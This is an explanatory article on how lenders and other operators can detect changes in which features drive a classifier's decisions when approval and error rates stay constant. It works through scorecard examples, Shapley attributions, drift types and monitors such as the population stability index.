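# Detecting changes in the reasons behind automated decisions when approval and error rates stay the same

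## What a decision rationale is, and how an approval rate can hide a change in it

Banks, hospitals and online services use classifiers, which are programs that take a description of a case and return one of a fixed set of labels, such as approve or refuse, fraud or genuine, urgent or routine. Each item in the description is called a feature. Most classifiers turn the features into a single number, the score, and then compare it with a threshold. Cases at or above the threshold get one label and the rest get the other. Engineers sometimes write the rule for the score by hand, but more often they fit it to past cases whose outcome they know.

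Credit scoring is a long-established use of automated decisions. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes the method in a chapter of the manual for examiners of credit card lending from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. According to the chapter, whose text dates from March 2007, a lender awards points for items on the application form, such as length of employment, time at the current address and income, and adds them up. It extends credit to applicants who score at or above a cut-off and refuses those who score below it.

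A lender cannot review every decision, so it watches figures computed over many of them. The approval rate is the share of applicants it accepts. The error rate is the share of decisions that turn out wrong, either loans to people who default or refusals of people who would have repaid. The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking without needing a threshold, as the probability that a randomly chosen good borrower has a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Ties count as half, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5. All three are outcome metrics, computed from scores, decisions and repayments without regard to how the classifier arrived at each score. A classifier can therefore have the same values for all three in two months even though different features drove its decisions.

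### Rationale and explanation

The decision rationale of a classifier consists of the features and computation that its output actually depends on, whether that dependence is sensible, unlawful or absurd. Other work uses "rationale" differently. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) uses it for the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as a legal rule, so a program can give right answers without having found the rationale. In work on text classifiers, a rationale is often an excerpt. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) defines it as a short selection of words that suffices to reach nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

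An explanation is an account of that dependence, and it can be wrong. With a two-feature scorecard, anyone can read the dependence off the table of points. With a neural network or a model made of hundreds of decision trees, people rely on software that estimates the dependence, usually as a set of attributions. An attribution is a number for how far one feature moved one prediction up or down from a baseline. Lobet and Chiaromonte warn in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) that many existing methods offer little guarantee of reflecting how the model made its prediction. They imagine a network that detects cancer from irrelevant artefacts in the scan while its explanation highlights plausible tissue, so clinicians trust it for the wrong reasons.

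Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the rationale, and researchers test it by changing the inputs that the explanation names. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) replaces the values of the five features that an explanation ranks highest for a transaction with their medians from the training period, then scores the transaction again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation named the wrong features. Ozechi distinguishes faithfulness from stability because a ranking of features can stay the same from one period to the next and still have little to do with the output, so a stable explanation is weak evidence that the rationale has not changed.

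### A lender in January and in June

Suppose a lender awards applicants points for income, only after checking payslips, and for length of employment, on the applicant's word. Lenders have this kind of latitude, since the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) expects card issuers to set their own guidelines for the level and type of documentation behind their decision factors. The lender adds up the points and approves applicants who score 10 or more. One hundred people apply in January and another hundred in June.

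| Month | Applicants | Income points | Employment points | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 8 | 2 | 10 | approve |
| January | 40 | 3 | 2 | 5 | refuse |
| June | 60 | 2 | 8 | 10 | approve |
| June | 40 | 2 | 3 | 5 | refuse |

The approval rate is 60 per cent in both January and June, and the distribution of scores is also the same, with 60 applicants scoring ten and 40 scoring five. Yet average income points fall from 6 to 2, and average employment points rise from 2 to 6. In January, income points alone are enough to tell who was approved and employment points give no information about it, while in June the reverse is true.

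The error rate and AUC can also stay the same. Suppose that in each month 54 of the 60 applicants with a score of 10 would repay, and 10 of the 40 with a score of 5. Of every 100 applicants, the lender then approves 6 who won't repay and refuses 10 who would. In both months the error rate is 16 per cent and the AUC is 0.84.

The lender's rule never changed. A point for employment counted as much in January as in June, and a refused January applicant with 3 income points could have been approved by claiming a career worth 7 points instead of 2. For a fixed model, a change of rationale means a change in which features account for the decisions across the people who apply. This change matters for fraud because June's decisions depended on employment, which the lender doesn't check and which is easier to fake than income. Applicants' claims about employment supplied 2 of the 10 points behind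 each approval in January and 8 of the 10 in June, when they also made the whole difference between approval and refusal.

### Putting numbers on the change

The Shapley value is an attribution that comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint gain among the players. For a classifier, the features are the players and the prediction is the gain. In the notation of Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features and $T$ any subset that leaves out feature $j$. Let $\text{val}(T)$ be the average score when the features in $T$ keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the baseline data, minus the overall average score. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is then

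$$S_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(\text{val}(T \cup \{j\}) - \text{val}(T)\bigr)$$

The difference in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $j$ joins the features in $T$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $j$. The sum is therefore the feature's average effect over all orders of adding features. It follows that the attributions for one applicant $x$ always add up to the prediction minus the baseline average:

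$$\sum_{j \in N} S_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

With two features there are only two orders. The baseline here is January, when the average applicant had 6 income points, 2 employment points and a score of 8. A June baseline would give different numbers. Suppose a June applicant has 2 income points and 8 employment points. If income comes first, it lowers the score from 8 to 4 (−4), and employment then raises it to 10 (+6). If employment comes first, it raises the score from 8 to 14 (+6), and income then lowers it to 10 (−4). The two orders agree because the scorecard only adds. For a linear model with independent features, Mougan and colleagues give the shortcut $a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, the feature's weight times its difference from its average. Both weights here are 1, so the shortcut also gives −4 for income and +6 for employment.

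| Group | Income attribution | Employment attribution | Sum (score minus 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, approved (60) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| January, refused (40) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| June, approved (60) | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| June, refused (40) | −4 | +1 | −3 |

January's attributions average zero for each feature. June's average −4 for income and +4 for employment, since (60 × 6 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 4. June's averages sum to zero because the mean score is 8 in both months. The last column of the table is therefore the same in January and June. A lender who charts only scores is in effect charting that column, and would miss the switch from income to employment, which appears in the two columns before it.

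### Three routes to a changed rationale

New inputs can reach a fixed model, a new model can replace the old one, or somebody can bring about either change on purpose.

The lender's June is an example of the first route. Let $X$ be the features and $Y$ the true outcome. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between features and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions from socio-economic factors and whose customer base changes over time. In concept drift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of $X$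 and $Y$, including a change in $P(X)$ alone.

The narrower sense is worth keeping because the two kinds of change affect a fixed model differently. Covariate shift can change which features separate approved applicants from refused ones. When concept drift occurs without any change in the inputs, the model still gives the same people the same scores for the same reasons, and only its accuracy falls. In June, the lender faces only covariate shift if the new applicants really have long careers and modest pay, and repay as such people always have. If many of them invented their careers, stated employment no longer predicts repayment as it used to, and the lender faces concept drift as well.

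Covariate shift is so common that detecting it is, by itself, of little use to an operator. Ozechi compared four later periods of a public dataset of card transactions with the period before them. Depending on the period, between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 features had shifted significantly, while two separate tests detected no change in the relation between features and fraud. Most of the shifts were slight, but with 59,054 transactions in each period even slight shifts reach statistical significance. The anomaly detector in that study did lose accuracy over the four periods, so the study is not an example of a metric staying steady. A shift matters when it affects the features that most influence the decisions. *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from Amazon Web Services, illustrates a drastic case with an invented admissions model in which the attribution of the SAT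 score falls from 0.70 to 0.10 while that of class rank rises from 0.05 to 0.70.

The second way a rationale can change is through a new model. According to the FDIC chapter on scoring, lenders eventually alter most models to respond to changes in the environment or to build in better understanding. Some researchers measure the effect on the rationale directly. *Delta-Audit* (2025) tracks how a model's reliance shifts between features after fine-tuning, new settings or editing. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) ranks the features that shape each year's credit model and compares the rankings over time.

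Experiments by Steging and colleagues show how much two models can differ despite similar accuracy. They generated artificial claims under a fictional welfare rule with six conditions. They trained one group of networks on 50,000 claims in which ineligible claimants could fail several conditions at once, and a second group on 50,000 in which ineligible claimants failed exactly one. On new claims of the first kind, the simplest networks from the two groups were right 99.8 and 99.6 per cent of the time. The team then tested the networks on claims that met every condition except possibly one, so that eligibility depended on that condition alone. When the condition was pensionable age, the first group scored 60 per cent and the second 98.5. When it was a rule about distance from a hospital, they scored 64 and 97. Guessing would have scored about 50. The first group could classify claims of the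 first kind accurately without applying these two conditions reliably, because most ineligible claimants failed several conditions. An earlier study of the same rule had found that four of the six conditions were enough to classify nearly 99 per cent of such claims correctly. An agency that replaced one network with the other would have recorded a change of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy on such claims.

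Deliberate manipulation, the third route, also works by changing either the inputs or the model. In evasion, people change their own inputs to get the decision they want from a fixed model. For the June lender, a false entry under employment is enough. In poisoning, they alter the training data so that the next model behaves as they want. For example, they may plant a backdoor, which makes the model respond to a rare input pattern but leaves ordinary cases unaffected. Insiders can alter the model directly. The FDIC warns that inappropriate alterations to a model can result in "dodging risk limits or disguising losses", and it wants controls that let only approved parties change the code. Ordinary drift leaves the approval rate unchanged only by chance, but a manipulator who knows that the lender watches the rate has a reason to keep it level.

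### Why the rates stay level

In June, two effects cancelled exactly by coincidence. Other causes hide a change in the rationale more reliably. For example, a change that affects only a small group barely moves a rate computed over all applicants. If the group makes up 1 applicant in 100, reversing every decision within it moves the approval rate by at most one percentage point.

The error rate and the AUC also depend on true outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, and these arrive late. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, for example, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind within 24 months. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, where disputes and investigations take time. *Evidence Sufficiency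 Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that card issuers can treat the remaining transactions as labelled within several days, once customers have had time to react, while outcomes in clinical prediction may take years. Suppose that invented careers cut the number of good borrowers among June's 60 approvals from 54 to 40. The error rate would rise from 16 to 30 per cent, but the lender might not be able to calculate it until the year after next.

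A lender does not learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so no real lender could observe the 10 mistaken refusals in the example. Model builders instead make assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed because, as the FDIC explains, lending to them just to improve the model would cost too much. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) covers the general problem, in which the model's own prediction affects which outcomes become visible, and concludes that the resulting selection bias invalidates the naive estimate of performance. A change in the lender's rationale therefore also changes whose repayments enter the error rate.

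The approval rate can even be constant by construction. If the lender sets the cut-off each month so that the top 60 per cent of scores pass, it approves 60 per cent of applicants (ties aside) whatever the score depends on, even if the score is a random number. Suppose that in July the lender adopts a scorecard that drops income, and June's hundred applicants apply again. Each now scores either 8 or 3, so the old cut-off of 10 would approve nobody, which the lender would notice. It lowers the cut-off to 8, and the approval rate returns to 60 per cent.

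VantageScore's *Implementing a New Credit Score in Lender Strategies* (2020), a guide by the developer of a rival to FICO, recommends this kind of adjustment when a lender changes scores. It tells lenders to find the new cut-off that matches either the old default rate or the old population volume. In its sample table, an old score of 700 to 704 holds the same place in the population as a new score of 706 to 710, so a cut-off of 700 would become 706. The guide adds that "while volumes will be consistent, the specific consumers may be different". According to the FDIC, when a model's performance erodes, one of the most common and often the easiest remedies is to adjust the cut-off to maintain a targeted loss rate. A rate that the lender holds at a target gives little warning of a change, so it would be better to monitor the cut-off, which moved from 10 to 8 in July.

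Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018), a post by the credit bureau, describes how lenders can find out who gained and who lost from a new model by comparing the people only the new model would approve with those only the old one would. This is more informative than the approval rate because it can reveal a change when the rate stays the same. But it needs two models, so it cannot be used for June, when the applicants changed and the scorecard stayed the same. In July it would show no difference, because the old and new scorecards approve the same 60 people, even though the new one no longer counts income.

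## What proofs and counterexamples establish

If the lender has only one scorecard to examine, it can compare the distribution of attributions in June with the distribution in January. Mougan and colleagues call a difference between the two an explanation shift. Short algebra and a few very small examples establish what this comparison can detect in principle and what it must miss.

### A change in scores implies a change in attributions

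If the model and the baseline stay fixed, a change in the distribution of scores implies a change in the distribution of attributions. Each applicant's score is the sum of their attributions plus a constant $c$, the average score over the baseline data, so if the attributions had the same distribution in January and June, the scores would too. Mougan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for individual cases, that if two cases have different predictions, at least one of their attributions must differ.

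The proof relies only on the fact that the attributions sum to the prediction minus a constant. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) call this property efficiency in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Other attribution methods also have it, including integrated gradients, a method for differentiable models such as neural networks. Its attributions sum to the prediction minus the prediction for one fixed reference case.

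The baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose every applicant has one more income point in a later month than in January, so that 60 applicants score 11 and 40 score 6. The lender still approves 60. Measured against January's average, the income attributions change from +2 and −3 to +3 and −2. If the lender recalculates the average from the new month's data, the attributions are +2 and −3 again and no longer show the change.

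The proof also concerns the joint distribution, meaning the combinations of attributions that occur together. The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives a counterexample to checking one feature at a time. It compares two groups of people, but it also works for two months. Two features are each 0 or 1, equally often, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2$. In the first month the two features are always equal, so every score is 0. In the second month they always differ, so every score is 1 or −1. The attribution of $x_1$ is +0.5 for half the applicants and −0.5 for the other half in both months, and the same is true of $x_2$, so a lender with a separate chart for each feature would see no change. Only the pairing is different, as the two attributions cancel in the first month and reinforce each other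 in the second.

When the average score changes, at least one feature's average attribution must change too, because the average attributions add up to the average score minus $c$.

With a fixed model and baseline, an applicant's inputs determine the attributions, so a change in the joint distribution of attributions implies a change in the joint distribution of inputs. An attribution monitor therefore cannot detect anything that a perfect input monitor would miss, but it ignores input changes that don't affect the model's output. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a linear model with three features, the last of which has no influence on the output. If that feature's distribution shifts, an input monitor raises an alarm, but an attribution monitor does not, because the feature's attribution stays at 0. This filtering is useful where most inputs shift, as in Ozechi's card transactions.

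### The same scores from different attributions

The distribution of attributions can change even when the distribution of scores does not. The lender's June example shows this, and Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample with continuous features. Their model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is uniform between 1 and 2, and the two are independent. In the new data, they are still independent, but $x_1$ is uniform between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. Because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, the scores have exactly the same distribution as before.

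Both published accounts of the example get that distribution wrong. Mougan and colleagues describe it as uniform between 0 and 3, and Mougan Navarro as uniform between 1 and 3. The score is the sum of two independent uniform variables of equal width, so its distribution is triangular. It runs from 1 to 3 and peaks at 2, because far more pairs of values add up to about 2 than to nearly 1 or nearly 3. Three quarters of the scores fall between 1.5 and 2.5, whereas a uniform distribution on (1, 3) would put half there. Neither mistake affects the argument, which needs only that the two distributions are identical.

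With the training data as the baseline, the averages are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, and the attributions are $x_1 - 0.5$ and $x_2 - 1.5$.

| Data | Score | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | triangular on (1, 3) | uniform on (−0.5, 0.5) | uniform on (−0.5, 0.5) |
| New | triangular on (1, 3) | uniform on (0.5, 1.5) | uniform on (−1.5, −0.5) |

The old and new ranges do not overlap, so a single new case can reveal the change. Yet no output monitor could detect it, however much data it had, and a lender with any fixed cut-off would approve the same share of applicants as before. When Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples of each kind, a standard statistical test found no difference between the two sets of predictions but did find a difference in the attributions of both features.

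The attribution monitor would also miss this change if the analyst recalculated the baseline. The new averages are 1.5 and 0.5, and subtracting them makes both attributions uniform on (−0.5, 0.5) again.

### What nobody can find without outcomes

A model can also go from always right to always wrong while its scores and attributions stay the same. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, a post on Google's cloud blog, construct an example using XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. The true outcome is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, but the model outputs $x_1$. The training data are an equal mix of (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the production data are an equal mix of (1, 1) and (0, 1).

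| Data | $(x_1, x_2)$ | True outcome | Model's output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Production | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Production | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If 1 means approve, the approval rate is 50 per cent throughout and the attributions do not change, but accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 0. The attributions are correct, because the model still depends on $x_1$ alone, as it did in training. Its decision rationale is the same but no longer produces correct decisions.

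An input monitor would catch this case, since $x_2$ goes from always 0 to always 1. The rule linking both inputs to the outcome stays the same, so this is strictly a case of covariate shift. Taly and Sato therefore advise operators to monitor both attributions and inputs. If nobody had recorded $x_2$, however, the only input would be $x_1$, which has the same distribution as before, although its relation to the outcome has reversed. This would be concept drift, and no monitor without access to outcomes could detect it.

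Under concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. If the model and the distribution of its inputs stay the same, everything computed from them, including scores, decisions and attributions, has the same distribution as before. Any alarm based on these figures will therefore go off exactly as often after the shift as it did before. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. A lender that analyses attributions still has to wait for repayment data to detect this kind of change.

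Taly and Sato also describe the opposite error. If production data contain only the case (1, 0), the attribution of $x_1$ changes greatly, to +0.5 for everyone, but the model is still always right. An explanation shift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy, so it is a reason to investigate a model but a poor substitute for measuring its error rate.

Once outcomes arrive, attributions can help detect concept drift, because the operator can fit a second model to the new outcomes and compare its attributions with those of the first. Mougan Navarro works through a case with two independent features that have the same distribution. The outcome depends on them with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the old data, and the weights are swapped in the new data. The distributions of the inputs, the outcomes and the two models' predictions stay the same. The swap does show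 up in the attributions of the first feature, which change from $\alpha(x_1 - \mu)$ to $\beta(x_1 - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the feature's average.

### Models that agree on every past case

In that example, real-world conditions changed and the second model reflected the change. Two models built from exactly the same data can also have different rationales.

Suppose a lender records in two ways whether an applicant has a full-time job. Feature $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant's payslips show one, and $x_2$ is 1 if the applicant ticks a box on the application form. The two features are equal in every past record. Scorecard A uses only the payslips, $f_A = x_1$, and scorecard B uses only the box, $f_B = x_2$. The two scorecards agree on each past applicant's score, so they have the same approval rate, error rate and AUC on past data. A list of past applicants whom only one scorecard would approve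 is empty. Any mixture $w x_1 + (1-w) x_2$ also gives the same scores, so the records cannot determine $w$.

The scorecards can give different scores when someone changes only $x_2$. An applicant without a full-time job who ticks the box has the features (0, 1), which A scores as 0 and B as 1. Under B, ticking the box is enough to get the loan. The lender can't see this in the past data, because no one in them ticked the box falsely.

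Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named the general phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019), Breiman worried that when several models fit equally well but imply different explanations of how the data came about, people cannot tell which explanation is correct. The lender has an easier question, which is what its own scorecard depends on. This has one definite answer for A and another for B, even if both fit the data equally well.

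Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity only for a more visible problem, in which equally accurate models give conflicting predictions on the training data. Their example has 100 people, 25 for each combination of two yes-or-no features, whose outcomes follow the XOR pattern. A linear classifier can get at most 75 of them right, and four different classifiers do so. Any two of the four disagree about 50 people. Two of them also have the same approval rate, 25 per cent, but one approves only the people with (0, 1) and the other only those with (1, 0).

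How far can two such models disagree? On a yes-or-no question they can conflict about a person only if one of them is wrong. The number of conflicts is therefore at most the errors of the first plus the errors of the second. If the first model has error rate $R$ and the second is allowed to be worse by at most $\epsilon$, Marx and colleagues' bound on the share of conflicting predictions is

$$\delta_\epsilon \le 2R + \epsilon$$

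In the running example the lender's error rate is 16 per cent, so a rival model with the same error rate could reverse up to 32 decisions in 100 without changing any of the usual figures. This happens if the rival corrects all 16 of the lender's mistakes but refuses 10 good borrowers whom the lender approves and approves 6 bad ones whom the lender refuses. Like the lender, the rival then approves 60 applicants, 6 of whom won't repay, and turns away 10 who would. A lower error rate leaves less room for such conflicts, and an error rate of zero leaves none. Even then, two models can make the same decisions for different reasons, as scorecards A and B show.

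D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the process that produces models. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which is the same kind of data as the training data but set aside for testing. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. The weight $w$ above is such an unknown. If only held-out performance counts, details such as the random numbers that start the training determine which of these predictors is chosen, and the predictors may behave very differently once in use.

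D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which using the wrong feature makes a model more accurate on the available data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model on those data had to use them, and better training of the same kind would not have helped. With an underspecified process, an equally accurate model with a sound rationale may well exist, but the lender has no assurance of getting it. The remedies they describe include contrastive evaluations, which alter an input in a chosen way and check whether the output responds as it should. For scorecards A and B, flipping the box on one old application would be enough.

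Experiments on retrained models have measured how often such differences occur in practice. The type of Shapley value the lender computes determines whether attributions can reveal them before anyone exploits them.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

In the Shapley formula, there are two ways to let the features outside $T$ vary. The interventional version takes them from the baseline data without regard to the values in $T$. The conditional version takes them only from baseline records that match the applicant on $T$:

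$$\text{interventional:}\quad \text{val}(T) = E[f(x_T, X_{\text{rest}})] - E[f(X)]$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \text{val}(T) = E[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T] - E[f(X)]$$

The choice between the conditional and interventional versions makes no difference when the features are independent, but it matters for scorecards A and B. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses essentially the same example to argue for the interventional version. Suppose half of the past applicants are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0), so the average score is 0.5, and take an applicant with (1, 1) under scorecard A. If $x_2$ comes first in the conditional version, the expected score is averaged over only the past applicants with $x_2 = 1$, who all have $x_1 = 1$ too. The expected score therefore rises from 0.5 to 1, and $x_1$ then adds nothing. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets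 the whole 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25, although A does not use $x_2$. In the interventional version, setting $x_2$ to 1 while $x_1$ varies freely leaves the expected score at 0.5, so $x_2$ gets 0 in either order.

| Scorecard | Interventional $x_1$ | Interventional $x_2$ | Conditional $x_1$ | Conditional $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (payslip) | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
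| B (box) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The two scorecards have different interventional values but identical conditional values. A conditional average uses the model's scores only on combinations of features that occur in the baseline data, so any two models that agree on all of those combinations give identical conditional values for every applicant with one of them. The conditional values differ only when a mismatched application such as (0, 1) arrives, and by then the scores differ too. The interventional calculation runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the start, where A and B disagree.

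Critics of the interventional version object to this step because it scores cases that may be impossible, such as a person aged 20 with 30 years of employment, and a model's output for such cases may mean nothing. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional values in risk management for this reason, while Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional ones for almost every purpose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version requires an additional model of how the features depend on one another, and that model may be wrong.

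Conditional values also give credit to features that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, examined a linear model for diabetes that ignored 7 of its 10 variables, and all seven got non-zero conditional attributions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data without body mass index, which still got conditional credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Some see this effect as an advantage, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out that it could help expose a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive feature its builders left out.

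Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between conditional and interventional values depends on the purpose. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional values for a sparse linear model recovered more of the 40, because they spread credit to genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with ones it did. On loans from the lending site LendingClub, interventional values did better. The team ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them in turn with the average, and found that the predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This second result nearly follows from the definition of interventional values, but it does show what they measure. In a linear model, the interventional attribution is $a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the amount by which the prediction changes when feature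 $j$ is set to its average.

Interventional values are better suited to detecting a changed decision rationale, because the question is which inputs the output depends on. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the program, and the intervention changes only the entered values. This distinction fits the lender's problem well, since an applicant who invents a career intervenes in the same sense, changing the form but not the actual career. The impossible cases are also less of a problem here, because a fraudster may well submit one.

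### When the inputs of a linear model become correlated

The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction between two sources. Suppose a linear model $f(x) = \gamma + a x_1 + b x_2$ is trained on independent, normally distributed features. In the new data, each feature keeps its distribution, but the two have correlation $\rho$. Mougan and colleagues claim that the Shapley values change, so attributions can be used to detect a shift that separate tests on each feature would miss. Taly and Sato warn that in a linear model, each feature's attribution drifts only as much as the feature itself, so monitoring attributions would miss a change in correlation.

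Taly and Sato are right about interventional values, because the attribution $a(x_1 - \mu_1)$ depends on $x_1$ alone. If the distribution of $x_1$ stays the same, the distribution of its attribution does too, however $x_2$ changes.

Mougan and colleagues' claim holds for conditional values, provided that the analyst re-estimates them on the new data. To keep the algebra short, let both weights and both standard deviations be 1, and write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the distances of the features from their averages. Once the features are correlated, a high $x_1$ makes a high $x_2$ more likely, and the expected value of $d_2$ given $x_1$ is $\rho d_1$. If $x_1$ comes first, it therefore moves the expected score by $d_1 + \rho d_1$. If it comes second, it adds whatever $x_2$ has not yet accounted for, which is $d_1 - \rho d_2$. The average of the two is

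$$S_1 = d_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(d_1 - d_2)$$

With $\rho = 0$, the attribution is $d_1$, as before, and its variance is 1. With $\rho = 0.5$, the variance is about 1.31, so a test on this one feature's attributions can detect the shift. If the analyst instead keeps the conditional averages estimated from the training data, where the features were independent, the attribution is still $d_1$ and the test doesn't detect the shift.

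However, re-estimated attributions can change when the applicants change, even if the score depends on its inputs in the same way as before. Suppose the model ignores the second feature, so that $b = 0$. The same calculation gives $x_2$ an attribution of $\tfrac{\rho}{2} d_2$. The attribution was 0 before the features became correlated, so the lender would record growing reliance on a feature that its scorecard does not use.

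In the example with both weights equal to 1, the shift raises the variance of the score from 2 to $2 + 2\rho$. An output monitor that tests the whole distribution of scores can therefore detect it, even though a lender with its cut-off at the average score would still approve half of the applicants. A test of the joint distribution of the interventional attributions can also detect the shift, because that distribution must change when the distribution of scores does. Taly and Sato's warning is about tests that examine one feature at a time.

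The result also holds only for models without interactions, where the effect of one feature does not depend on the value of another. Suppose the model multiplies its features, $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, and in the baseline both are independent and have an average of 0. Knowing only one feature then does not change the expected score, and each feature gets the interventional attribution $x_1 x_2 / 2$. If the features become correlated, the average attribution rises from 0 to $\rho/2$ (with standard deviations of 1), so a monitor that charts one feature at a time can detect the change against a fixed baseline. The lender in the running example uses a scorecard that only adds points, which has no interactions, so it would have to test its attributions jointly.

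## How monitors compare reasons over time

To compare June with January, a lender needs a record from each month, a formula for the difference between them, and a threshold for raising an alarm. The lender can record scores, applications or attributions, and each choice limits which changes it can detect.

### The population stability index

The usual output monitor in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the range of scores into bins, often ten, and works out the share of applicants in each bin in the reference month, $p_i$, and in the new month, $q_i$. The index is

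$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A bin adds nothing to the index if its share stays the same and a positive amount if its share rises or falls, so a rise in one bin can't offset a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and a value above 0.25 means it has changed a lot. The formula doesn't use outcomes, so the lender can compute the index as soon as it has a month's applications. The index is 0 in June because the scores have the same distribution as in January.

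The same formula also works for the values of a single feature, and lenders often call that version the characteristic stability index. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* offers PSI for both inputs and predictions, alongside alternatives such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the lender sorts income points into two bins, five or more and fewer than five. January's shares are 60 and 40 per cent, and June's are 0 and 100. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so practitioners replace an empty bin with a small share. With 1 per cent in place of 0 and 99 in place of 100, the index is

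$$(0.01 - 0.60)\ln\frac{0.01}{0.60} + (0.99 - 0.40)\ln\frac{0.99}{0.40} \approx 2.95$$

Employment points move the opposite way and also give 2.95. Both figures are more than ten times the threshold for a large change, so the per-feature version detects the change in the lender example without any attributions.

Attributions are useful where the per-feature index is too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Like any input monitor, the index doesn't depend on the model, so a feature with a weight of zero can score 2.95 as easily as income does. For the same reason, the index can't detect a change of model. When the lender drops income from its scorecard in July, every per-feature index is 0 because the applications are the same as June's. The index for scores would rise because the scores are lower, unless the lender rescaled them to match the old ones.

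### Change in mean absolute attribution

An attribution monitor needs access to the model as well as the applications, because the software has to score many altered versions of each one. Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning, reduces the results to one number per feature. It averages the sizes of the feature's attributions, ignoring their signs, and subtracts the same average for the reference data:

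$$D_j = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{x \in \text{new}} |S_j(x)| \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in \text{reference}} |S_j(x)|$$

Here $n'$ and $n$ are the numbers of new and reference cases. In January, income attributions were +2 for 60 applicants and −3 for 40, so their absolute values average 2.4. The signed values would average zero, as if income had played no part. From the January baseline to June, the average absolute attribution rose from 2.4 to 4.0 for income and from 0 to 4.0 for employment.

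Taly and Sato considered the KS test and other comparisons of whole distributions, but preferred this simpler one partly because its result is in units of the prediction. A change of 4.0 for employment means four points on the lender's score. The operator sets a separate threshold for each feature, so an alert shows which feature changed. For a model with several classes, Taly and Sato recommend computing attributions for the predicted class. But for a fraud model, it is reasonable to always use the fraud class, because later steps in the process use the fraud score.

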